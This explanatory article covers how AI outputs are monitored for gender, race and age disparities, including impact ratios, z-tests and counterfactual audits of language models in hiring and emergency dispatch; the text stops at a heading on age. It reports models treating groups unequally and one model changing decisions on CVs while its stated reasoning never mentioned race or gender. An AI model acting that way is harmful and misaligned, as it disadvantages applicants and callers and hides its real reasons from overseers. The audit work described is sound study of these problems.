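# Monitoring AI outputs for demographic bias: how disparities by gender, race and age are measured and when they trigger review

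## What monitoring for demographic bias involves

Monitoring for demographic bias means repeatedly comparing an AI system's outputs across groups of people, usually by gender, race or age, while the system is in use. An employer might compare how often a screening model recommends men and women for interview. A lender might compare approval rates by race, and a chatbot operator might check whether users with different names get different salary advice. Most of these traits are protected characteristics, meaning the law restricts treating people differently because of them. When a difference exceeds a threshold the organisation set beforehand, people investigate the cause and decide whether to change anything.

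*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation. It finds that monitoring methods and even terminology are still immature. It also explains that testing before release is not enough, because laboratory conditions leave out most of what real users do, and current models can respond differently to the same input at different times.

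### Why one output seldom reveals a disparity

A rejected applicant sees one rejection. The model might have turned down a man with the same CV, or it might not, and nothing in the letter tells her which. A disparity is a property of many outputs compared by group, and it can be plain in the totals while every single case looks ordinary. (There are exceptions: a rejection that gives the applicant's sex as its reason needs no statistics.)

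The home-rental platform Airbnb is a clear example, although it is a marketplace rather than an AI model. The company took a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 and judged each guest's race from their first name and profile photo. Fortune (2022) reported that requests from Black guests succeeded 91.4% of the time and those from white guests 94.1%. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025), every group had a success rate above 90%, and the widest gap was between Black and white guests. Few guests could have noticed this gap from their own bookings, since most requests in both groups succeeded. But 8.6% of requests from Black guests failed, compared with 5.9% of those from white guests, which means Black guests' requests failed nearly 50% more often.

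Complaints are a weak way to find disparities. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that systems for reporting harmful outputs depend on users recognising the harm at the time, and people harmed by a pervasive pattern may not realise that it affects them. Reviewers can also make the reverse mistake of inferring a disparity from one shocking output, which may deserve correction without being evidence that a whole group fares worse.

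### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring teams log a system's outputs, attach group membership to them, compute a measure of disparity, and compare it with a baseline. They review any result that crosses an action threshold, act on what they find, and then repeat the measurement.

Monitoring for bias depends on detailed logs, because information that wasn't recorded at the time usually can't be recovered. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The platform returned profiles that matched a search, but nobody recorded whom it left out, so the audit could not establish whether searches passed over some groups more than others. Fuller logs can also put privacy at risk. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of activity can identify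 a user even when the name is missing.

The operator then assigns each record to a demographic group. People may state their own group, or the operator may estimate it from a proxy, meaning information such as a name or postcode that partly reveals a protected characteristic. For age, a simple rule is enough. The monitoring tool in Databricks' *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models* accepts an expression such as "age < 25" and compares people who fit it with everyone else. Group information is often missing, and in Barcelona 24% of the records had no gender listed.

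The simplest measure is the difference between two groups in how often they receive the favourable output. Red Hat's *Monitoring model bias*, the manual for a commercial AI platform, uses a loan model as an example. The user names the protected characteristic, the two groups, the favourable output (here, a prediction that the applicant will not default) and the number of recent predictions to include (here, 5,000). The tool then calculates the difference between the favourable rates of male-identifying applicants and everyone else, which is about 0.3 percentage points. The baseline, or point of comparison, is the other group's rate. An organisation could instead compare its outputs with the make-up of the local workforce or of the people who applied.

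Other measures compare how often the model was right about each group, which requires knowing the actual outcomes as well as the predictions. Databricks' tool also compares false positive rates (the share of people receiving the positive output among those who do not merit it). Actual outcomes are often learned late or never. Barcelona Activa, for example, did not systematically collect data on what employers did with its shortlists. Estimating fairness without such information is very hard, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey-style treatment of the problem, cites impossibility theorems that limit what any method can do.

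An action threshold is the size or certainty of a disparity that requires a set response. Red Hat's manual treats any difference within ten percentage points either way as reasonably fair, so the 0.3-point difference in the loan example triggers no response. When a batch is small, a few unusual cases can push the figure over a fixed limit by chance. To address this, the procedure in *Bias drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, computes a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true value, for each window of, say, two days. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range. With a limit of 0.1, a measured gap of 0.14 would trigger an alert if its interval ran from 0.11 to 0.17, but not if it ran from 0.06 to 0.22. (Amazon has since closed the service to new customers, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model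 Monitor availability change*.) If each window is judged alone, a small excess can still recur for months without triggering an alert. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) proposes keeping a running total of small excesses across windows.

Databricks suggests routing each alert to an on-call person or team, who must find out whether the gap is real, what causes it and whether there is a good reason for it. Flagged patterns and cases go into a review queue, an ordered list for people to examine. Many organisations seem to have thought least about this stage. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The organisation might retrain the model, drop an input, change a cut-off, withdraw the system or record why the gap should stand. The next round of measurement then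 tests whether the response worked.

The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms skewed, by sex and estimated race, which eligible users saw housing advertisements. Under a court settlement of June 2022, Meta built a system to reduce this skew and reported on it every four months, and the consultancy Guidehouse recalculated the results. The Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms* lists five such verifications between June 2023 and October 2024. Next TV reported in *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* that the oversight was due to run until June 2026.

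The baseline here was each advertisement's eligible audience, and the measure, which the settlement calls variance, was how far the actual audience differed from it. For May to August 2024, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that 93.7% of advertisements with at least 300 showings had a variance by sex of 10% or less, above the required 90.2%. By estimated race, 64.0% had a variance of 5% or less, above the required 56.8%. Meta therefore met every requirement, although more than a third of these advertisements exceeded the 5% limit for race.

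Compliance also depended on what Meta counted. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, objects that the measure counted showings rather than people, so an advertisement that reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times has a variance of zero. Meta could also have met the targets by showing advertisements less to the favoured group, without showing them more to others. Both objections concern the choice of measure. The arithmetic that Guidehouse checked was correct, but checking results against the agreed targets could not have corrected that choice.

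### One-off audits and continuous monitoring

An audit examines a system over a limited period and ends in a report. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Continuous monitoring repeats the measurement for as long as the system runs. Some monitors do this on a schedule. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes others that update an estimate of bias after every new observation.

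The date of an audit can greatly affect the size of the gap it finds. The Barcelona records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. It is unclear whether the process became fairer, because the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from roughly 18% to 9%. If women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, that fall alone would have halved the gap to a little over three points. The rest of the narrowing could reflect fairer selection or a change in who applied.

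Systems can also drift when employers change what they ask for, vendors update their software, or outputs feed back into later inputs. For example, a model that recommends few women helps produce the hiring records used to train its successor. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) therefore recommends regularly recalculating fairness measures on recent data. However, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* notes that AIF360 and Fairlearn, two common open-source toolkits, measure fairness at only one point in time.

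Galdón-Clavell argues that continuous evaluation makes the organisation using the system responsible for it day to day, catches problems as they emerge, and leaves a record for later auditors. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Providers now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. But the employers and agencies that use the tools, rather than the providers, hold much of the relevant data.

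Even frequent measurement can miss disparities that a thorough audit would find. Women made up 51.5% of Barcelona Activa's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A monitor that tracked only those totals could have run for five years without an alert. The disparity emerged in an audit that split the data by salary. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men.

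### Decisions, scores and open-ended outputs

Decisions are the easiest outputs to monitor, because the monitor can define the favourable outcome in advance and count how often each group receives it. Scores take slightly more work. The monitor compares the groups' averages or whole distributions, or counts how many people in each group clear the organisation's cut-off. In both cases the main concern is allocational harm, the unequal distribution of jobs, loans or other opportunities.

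Text and images don't come labelled as favourable or unfavourable. Before anyone can compare a thousand reference letters, a person or another model has to measure something about each one, such as its length, its warmth or whether it mentions leadership. That choice largely determines which disparities the monitor can find. The gender, race or age being compared may be that of the user, the person described in the text or the person pictured. Raman and colleagues observe that much of the research on generated material concerns representational harm, where outputs misrepresent a group. For example, an image generator may draw nearly every engineer as a man without denying any particular woman a job. But the same output can both stereotype a group and harm individuals, as when a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries, which may cost them money.

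### Disparate impact and disparate treatment

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination that US law distinguishes, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. An example is an employer instructing a model to mark down women. A claimant has to prove the discriminatory motive, directly or by inference.

Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unjustified effect on a group, even without a discriminatory motive. For example, if a fire department makes every applicant lift 100 pounds and women pass less often than men, the rule's legality depends first on whether the job requires that strength. Even if it does, a claimant can win by showing that the department refused an alternative that would have met its needs with less effect on women. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop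 enforcing disparate impact, but the order left the statutes and court precedents in place. European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

Comparing outputs by group can show an unequal effect, which is the first part of a disparate impact case, but it cannot show whether the effect is justified. A gap between group totals also does not establish disparate treatment. For that, it is more useful to know whether the same applicant would have fared differently as a member of another group.

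### A screening example

Suppose a hypothetical model screens job applications from 1,000 men and 400 women and recommends some of the applicants for interview. Suppose also that we know exactly who is qualified, which no real employer can.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 600 | 180 |
| Applicants recommended | 500 | 152 |
| Qualified applicants recommended | 450 | 135 |
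| Unqualified applicants recommended | 50 | 17 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable output. Here, 500 of 1,000 men (50%) and 152 of 400 women (38%) received it. There are four views of what monitoring should look for, and they differ on whether this gap indicates a problem.

On the equal outcomes view, the groups should receive recommendations at similar rates, so a gap of 12 percentage points needs an explanation. On the equal treatment view, changing only an applicant's sex should not change the result, but the table doesn't show whether it would. Supporters of equal accuracy want the model to be right and wrong equally often for each group, and would note that it recommends three in four qualified men and three in four qualified women. Others hold that groups can differ for many legitimate reasons, so the gap alone should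 not prompt any response.

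## Equal outcomes: comparing selection rates

On the equal outcomes view, an employer whose model recommends 50% of men and 38% of women should explain the gap before it continues to use the model. Researchers call equal selection rates across groups demographic parity. Some people defend parity as a goal in itself, but under US employment law a large departure from parity is a reason to look closer.

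The main advantage of comparing selection rates is that a reviewer needs only each applicant's group and result. The reviewer does not have to examine the inner workings of the model, which a vendor may keep secret, or prove what anyone intended in building or buying it. The reviewer also does not need to know who would have done the job well, which employers almost never have on record for the people they rejected.

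Comparing selection rates also detects the effect of proxies, which are inputs that correlate with a trait such as sex. An employer can delete every applicant's sex from the data and still end up with a model that gives lower scores to applicants who attended a women's college or took a career break. Searching for such inputs one at a time is slow, and a model can combine several that look harmless to predict sex accurately. Selection rates reflect the combined effect of all these inputs, but do little to show which ones are responsible.

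### From Duke Power to the four-fifths rule

US law came to compare selection rates through a case about diplomas and aptitude tests. In the 1950s Duke Power, an electricity company, confined Black employees at one North Carolina plant to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 it began to require a high school diploma for the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act's employment provisions took effect, it added two aptitude tests. Neither requirement mentioned race, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had a diploma, compared with 18% of Black men. The tests probably made a bigger difference. In an earlier case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included these two.

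In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that good intent does not excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. An appeals court had found no intention to discriminate, and the company had offered to pay two-thirds of the cost of high school training for employees who lacked a diploma. The Supreme Court held that the employer still had to show that its requirements related to the work. Duke Power had never studied whether they did, and employees without diplomas or test scores were already doing the jobs satisfactorily. The Court linked the disparity to the inferior schooling that Black residents had received under segregation. The diploma requirement therefore worked much like a proxy in a model, bringing information about race into a decision that did not explicitly use it.

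*The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022) recounts that the Court repeated in 1975, in Albemarle Paper v. Moody, that an employer's good intent does not settle a case under Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. Employers still had no figure for how large a difference in selection rates was too large. In August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which provided one.

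The figure is four-fifths. In the version that the EEOC (2024) kept in the federal regulations, agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. (The EEOC voted to rescind these standards on 8 December 2026, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), but liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains.)

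A difference smaller than the rule's threshold may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference might not count if it is based on very few people, or if a special recruiting programme brought in an unusual set of applicants. If data are missing and the employer has fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. The Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group and expressly exclude age, although the same calculation works for any two groups.

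### The impact ratio and the z-test

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women in the screening example, it is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76, below the four-fifths line. The model would have had to recommend 160 women instead of 152 to reach the line, and 200 to match the men's rate.

The ratio measures the size of a gap, but a gap can also arise by luck. To judge that, reviewers often use a two-sample pooled z-test:

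z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The part after the division sign is the standard error, roughly the size of gap to expect from luck if both groups had the same chance of selection. In the example, p is 652 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.466, and the standard error is about 0.0295, so z is about 0.12 ÷ 0.0295, or 4.1. Reviewers commonly treat a z of at least 1.96 in either direction as statistically significant, because luck alone produces one that large about one time in twenty. Luck alone would produce a z of at least 4.1 in either direction about once in 20,000 times.

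The ratio and the z-test can lead to different conclusions. If eight more women were recommended, the ratio would be exactly 0.80, which meets the four-fifths rule, but z would still be about 3.4. If 50 of 100 men and 15 of 40 women were recommended, the ratio would be 0.75, which fails the rule, but z would be only about 1.3, so chance could reasonably explain the gap.

The ratio can also hide large relative differences in failure rates when nearly everyone succeeds. Airbnb's figures for Black and white guests give a ratio of 0.97, well above the 0.8 threshold, even though Black guests' requests failed nearly 50% more often. No group with a selection rate above 80% can fall below four-fifths of another group's rate. When few people succeed, a small gap can push the ratio below the threshold. Barcelona Activa's shortlisting rates for women and men in jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 were only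 two percentage points apart, but their ratio was 0.79. The four-fifths rule was written for hiring and promotion, and a monitor that applies it to something most users receive will miss many disparities.

### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence on what selection rates can show about hiring software in use comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the research. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

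Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations. On average, 58.2% of applications passed, and hiring managers were unlikely to look at the rest because the average position drew about 2,400 applications.

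The researchers first pooled all the applications. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, was about 0.90, which would not prompt a review under the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data.

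Next they tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
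|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% |

Without the correction, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82. Adverse impact by sex was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

About one in ten tested positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Part of the reason may be that a z-test detects a gap more easily where many people apply. Counting people instead of applications, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. (The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.)

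If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. These figures measure the size of the gap, but they don't show how many suitable applications the models wrongly rejected, because nobody knows how many of those applicants would have done the job well.

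The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model. In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Yet Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact among real applicants. A model can meet a constraint on the data used to build it and still select unequally from later applicants, which is a strong argument for counting outputs during use.

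The study lacks race data for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could collect it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact, because they could not test positions where too few people had stated their race. That is plausible for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the employers and applicants who supplied the information differ from those who did not.

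The researchers also had no measure of how good the applicants were or whether the games predicted success in the job, so they could not tell whether another screening method would have served employers equally well with less effect on Black and Asian applicants. They did not see whom the employers hired, or how the same employers would have chosen without the software. Without that comparison, the study does not establish Stanford HAI's claim that such tools "increase racial bias". The data end in 2022 and cover only one vendor's games, so they are weak evidence about the language models that now read CVs.

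### How pooling hid the disparities

Pooling selection rates across jobs can hide a disparity. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out when averaged, so the pooled rate doesn't show the disparity in finance.

A pooled figure can mislead even when one group does worse in every job, if that group applies more often to jobs where most people pass. The following numbers are invented:

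| | Warehouse job | Finance job | Both jobs pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black applicants recommended | 228 of 300 (76%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 252 of 400 (63%) |
| White applicants recommended | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Black rate ÷ white rate | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

Black applicants have a lower selection rate in both jobs, and a far lower one in finance, but a higher rate in the pooled column because three-quarters of them applied for the warehouse job. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also produce a false alarm. If each job selects men and women at the same rate but women apply more often to the competitive job, the pooled figures will show a gap that exists in neither job.

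Averaging the ratios of separate positions can also hide low ratios in individual positions. In the pymetrics data, the average impact ratio for Black applicants across positions was 0.84, lower than the pooled figure but still above 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged by occupational group, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, and those averages were based on ten positions or fewer. They had to check each position separately to find the 82 positions.

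Bommasani and colleagues argue that the Guidelines always required this, since the regulators wrote them to identify discrimination by a single employer and framed the test around the selection process for a job. They recommend that auditors of hiring software do the same. In an example from the official guidance on New York City's Local Law 144, however, a vendor can give an auditor data from many employers, and the calculation seems to merge all of it. An audit that merged the pymetrics data this way would have reported a lowest ratio by race of about 0.90 and found nothing to investigate.

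A job-level total can also hide a disparity at a single step, because an AI screen is usually only one step in filling a job. Under the Guidelines' "bottom line" policy, agencies that found no adverse impact in the whole process for a job would not usually examine its separate steps. Suppose a model passes far fewer women than men, and interviewers then favour the women who remain. The final hiring rates may be equal, but that does not help the women the model rejected. The policy described how the agencies would use their discretion and did not make every step lawful. An organisation that wants to check its model for disparities should compare selection rates at the model's own step as well as at the end.

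Comparing selection rates job by job still counts each application separately, so it doesn't show whether the same people are rejected repeatedly. Of the people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, a higher share than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions had been independent. The vendor can detect this pattern because it holds the records for all its clients, while an employer monitoring its own vacancies has no record of rejections elsewhere.

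### Unequal rates and unequal qualifications

Unequal selection rates may reflect unequal qualifications rather than bias. In the screening example, 60% of the men and 45% of the women are qualified, and the gap in recommendations matches that difference almost exactly.

Making the rates equal could also do harm. Raising women's selection rate to 50% takes 48 more recommendations, but the model has passed over only 45 qualified women, so at least three would have to go to unqualified women. The impact ratio would still reach 1 if all 48 went to unqualified women, which would leave the 45 no better off. It would also reach 1 if the employer withdrew recommendations from 120 men and recommended no more women.

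Most defenders of outcome comparisons accept all this, and reply that a disparity is only the start of an inquiry. The law they rely on treats disparities the same way. The Court wrote in Griggs that Congress did not intend to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, including an AI model, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, and other former officials defend disparate impact as "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring, in a statement quoted in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

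Investigators have long used employers' workforce figures in this way. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the annual reports that large companies filed on their workers' race and sex were often among the first things EEOC investigators looked at, though they were usually not enough to prove discrimination.

To answer Burrows's question, an employer has to validate the procedure by showing that it measures something the job needs. Under the EEOC text, an employer can do this in three ways. It can show that scores correlate with important parts of job performance, for instance by comparing employees' game scores with their later results. It can show that the test is a sample of the work itself, as a typing test is for a typist. Or it can show that the test measures a trait that matters for success in the job. Even if the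 procedure is validated, the employer should replace it with a comparable one that has less adverse impact, if one exists.

There is a further reply, which I find the more persuasive of the two.

Employers infer who is qualified from diplomas, test scores or managers' ratings, and the standard they choose may be the source of the disparity. If Duke Power had compared only employees with diplomas, its diploma requirement would have shown no racial disparity, because everyone in the comparison met it. The pymetrics models raise a similar problem, because their standard for a suitable applicant comes from people the employer has already hired. Adjusting for qualifications is reasonable once the employer has shown that its standard fits the job, but adjusting before then can hide the disparity that needs explaining.

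The reply works only if reviewers actually investigate the gap and can decide to leave it in place. An employer that treats 0.8 as a target has an incentive to adjust its numbers without asking what the job requires. In the screening example, a reviewer would ask how the employer established that 60% of the men and 45% of the women were qualified. If that evidence was sound, and no comparable procedure narrowed the gap, the employer could keep the model despite its ratio of 0.76.

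## Equal treatment: changing only the demographic cue

A counterfactual test can show whether any of the 248 women the model passed over in the screening example would have got an interview as men, which the selection rates can't show. The tester gives the model the same application twice, changing only a demographic cue such as the name, and compares the outputs. On the equal treatment view, this comparison is the one that matters.

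The main argument for the test is that it isolates a cause. A gap in selection rates can have several explanations, but in a counterfactual pair the experience, education and wording are the same. If the outputs differ systematically over many pairs, the cue must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Neither the test nor a comparison of selection rates requires access to the model's workings or a judgement of who was qualified, but only the test can reveal a problem before the model has judged any real applicants.

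### Correspondence studies of employers

Economists used this method on human employers long before anyone applied it to language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly assigning each a name that sounded White or African American. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. Better qualifications also increased callbacks more for these résumés, and the racial gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes.

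For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, employers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to contact applicants over forty.

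A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so these researchers had to vary their applications and compare averages. When a language model processes each request without access to earlier ones, a tester can give it exactly the same résumé under both names, thousands of times if necessary.

### Running the test on a language model

The tester begins with a template: a CV with a blank for the cue, plus the job advertisement and the instructions to the model. The cue may be a name, a pronoun, a stated age or a graduation year. Names should come from long lists, so that the result doesn't depend on what the model associates with any one name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. If the model gives scores instead,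 the tester subtracts the score for one version of the CV from the score for the other.

A model's answers can vary between runs, so testers run each version several times and average the results, or set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. The order in which candidates are listed can also affect the answer. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had models choose between two candidates and ran each comparison 20 times, listing the test candidate first in half of the runs.

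Suppose the employer in the screening example reruns all 400 women's applications with men's names and pronouns. These numbers are invented:

| | Recommended with a man's name | Not recommended with a man's name |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommended with a woman's name | 148 | 4 |
| Not recommended with a woman's name | 14 | 234 |

The model recommends 152 of the applications (38%) under women's names and 162 (40.5%) under men's names. Only the 18 applications whose result changed affect the difference. If b is the number that succeed only with a man's name, c the number that succeed only with a woman's name, and n the number of pairs, then:

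difference = (b − c) ÷ n = (14 − 4) ÷ 400 = 2.5 percentage points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n = √17.75 ÷ 400 ≈ 1.05 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.4 to 4.6 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the effect, and the employer should conclude that a woman's name lowers an applicant's prospects. But the effect is much smaller than the 12-point gap between men's and women's selection rates. Most of that gap must come from other differences between their applications, which could be qualifications, proxies for gender or both.

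### An audit of emergency police dispatch

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, wrote 15 emergency calls, each in two versions, and had 11 language models assign each version a priority from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate danger that needs specialised personnel). Five calls tested religious appearance, five tested gender and five tested race, but none tested age. The gender calls swapped a man for a woman. In the religion calls, only one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In the race calls, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race.

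Each model judged each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, which makes 19,800 classifications. The researchers varied the caller's opening and closing phrases between runs but kept them the same for both versions of a call.

Six of the calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking. The cue moved their priority by an average of 0.015 levels, counting shifts in either direction, because the models rated these calls 4 whoever was involved. In the other nine calls, where the danger was unclear, the average shift was 0.207 levels. The priority moved by at least half a level in 34 combinations of model, call and language, all of which involved these nine calls.

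The direction of the shift depended on the call as well as the cue:

| Call | Cue added or changed | Shift in English | Shift in Mandarin |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Muslim appearance or name | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man with a backpack lingers near a monument | Muslim appearance or name | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Caller followed home by a stranger | Caller is a woman, not a man | +0.267 | +0.368 |
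| Caller followed home by a man | Suspect described as Black | −0.220 | −0.110* |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Suspect described as Black | +0.116 | +0.062* |

*Not statistically significant.

A few models account for much of the monument result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin, while most models barely changed it. On average, gender effects were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and race effects about half as large. An agency that tested a model in one language, or averaged positive and negative shifts together, could easily have missed some of these differences.

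The race results are hard to interpret because the comparison version contained no racial description. Perhaps any added description of a suspect changes the priority, and a third version with "a white man" would have shown whether it does. The significance tests also probably overstate the evidence, because each set of 30 runs reused ten pairs of phrases with the temperature at zero and so contained much less information than 30 independent observations.

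The contrast between clear and ambiguous calls is more convincing because it appeared in all 11 models. It makes sense that a cue has more influence when the facts don't settle the answer. But a five-level scale can also hide small effects, because a model might lean slightly towards a lower priority and still answer 4. The audit did not establish the right priority for the ambiguous calls, so it shows unequal treatment but not which version the models got wrong.

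### Audits of résumé screening

Researchers have run many such tests on hiring, and their results differ on whom the models favour. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles with distinctively Black and White names. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Kline, Rose and Walters found about the same gap among human employers. The model also favoured men by 1.9 points.

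Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Of the 12 later models tested on gender, ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave better first overcorrected the old bias and then brought them closer to neutrality. That could be right, but their evidence about earlier models is weak because they tested only one from before 2024.

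Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bias in the same direction and showed that a simple test can miss it. All their prompts told the model not to discriminate. This kept racial gaps below 2 points in the four open models they tested when the prompt included little more than a CV. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description made little difference.

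The bias was also hard to predict, and the models' reasoning did not reveal it. When three commercial models had to answer yes or no, adding Meta's company description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer eliminated these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic cue changed, but never mentioned race or gender in explaining those decisions.

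Bias can return when prompts become realistic, so an employer that has tested only a bare template knows little about the system it uses. Karvonen and Marks had more success altering the models' internal calculations. They identified the pattern of activity that distinguishes groups of candidates, such as Black and White, and shifted it to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most employers that rent a commercial model don't have.

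Salary estimates tend to favour men instead. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) added male and female identities to 2,484 anonymous CVs and asked five mostly older models what each candidate should earn. Every model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences between studies could come from the choice of models, but the same model can also favour women in one task and men in another. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reports that Nghiem and colleagues found this in 2024, when two models preferred candidates with female names in hiring decisions but assigned them lower salaries. An employer that uses a model for both tasks should test both.

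### Age

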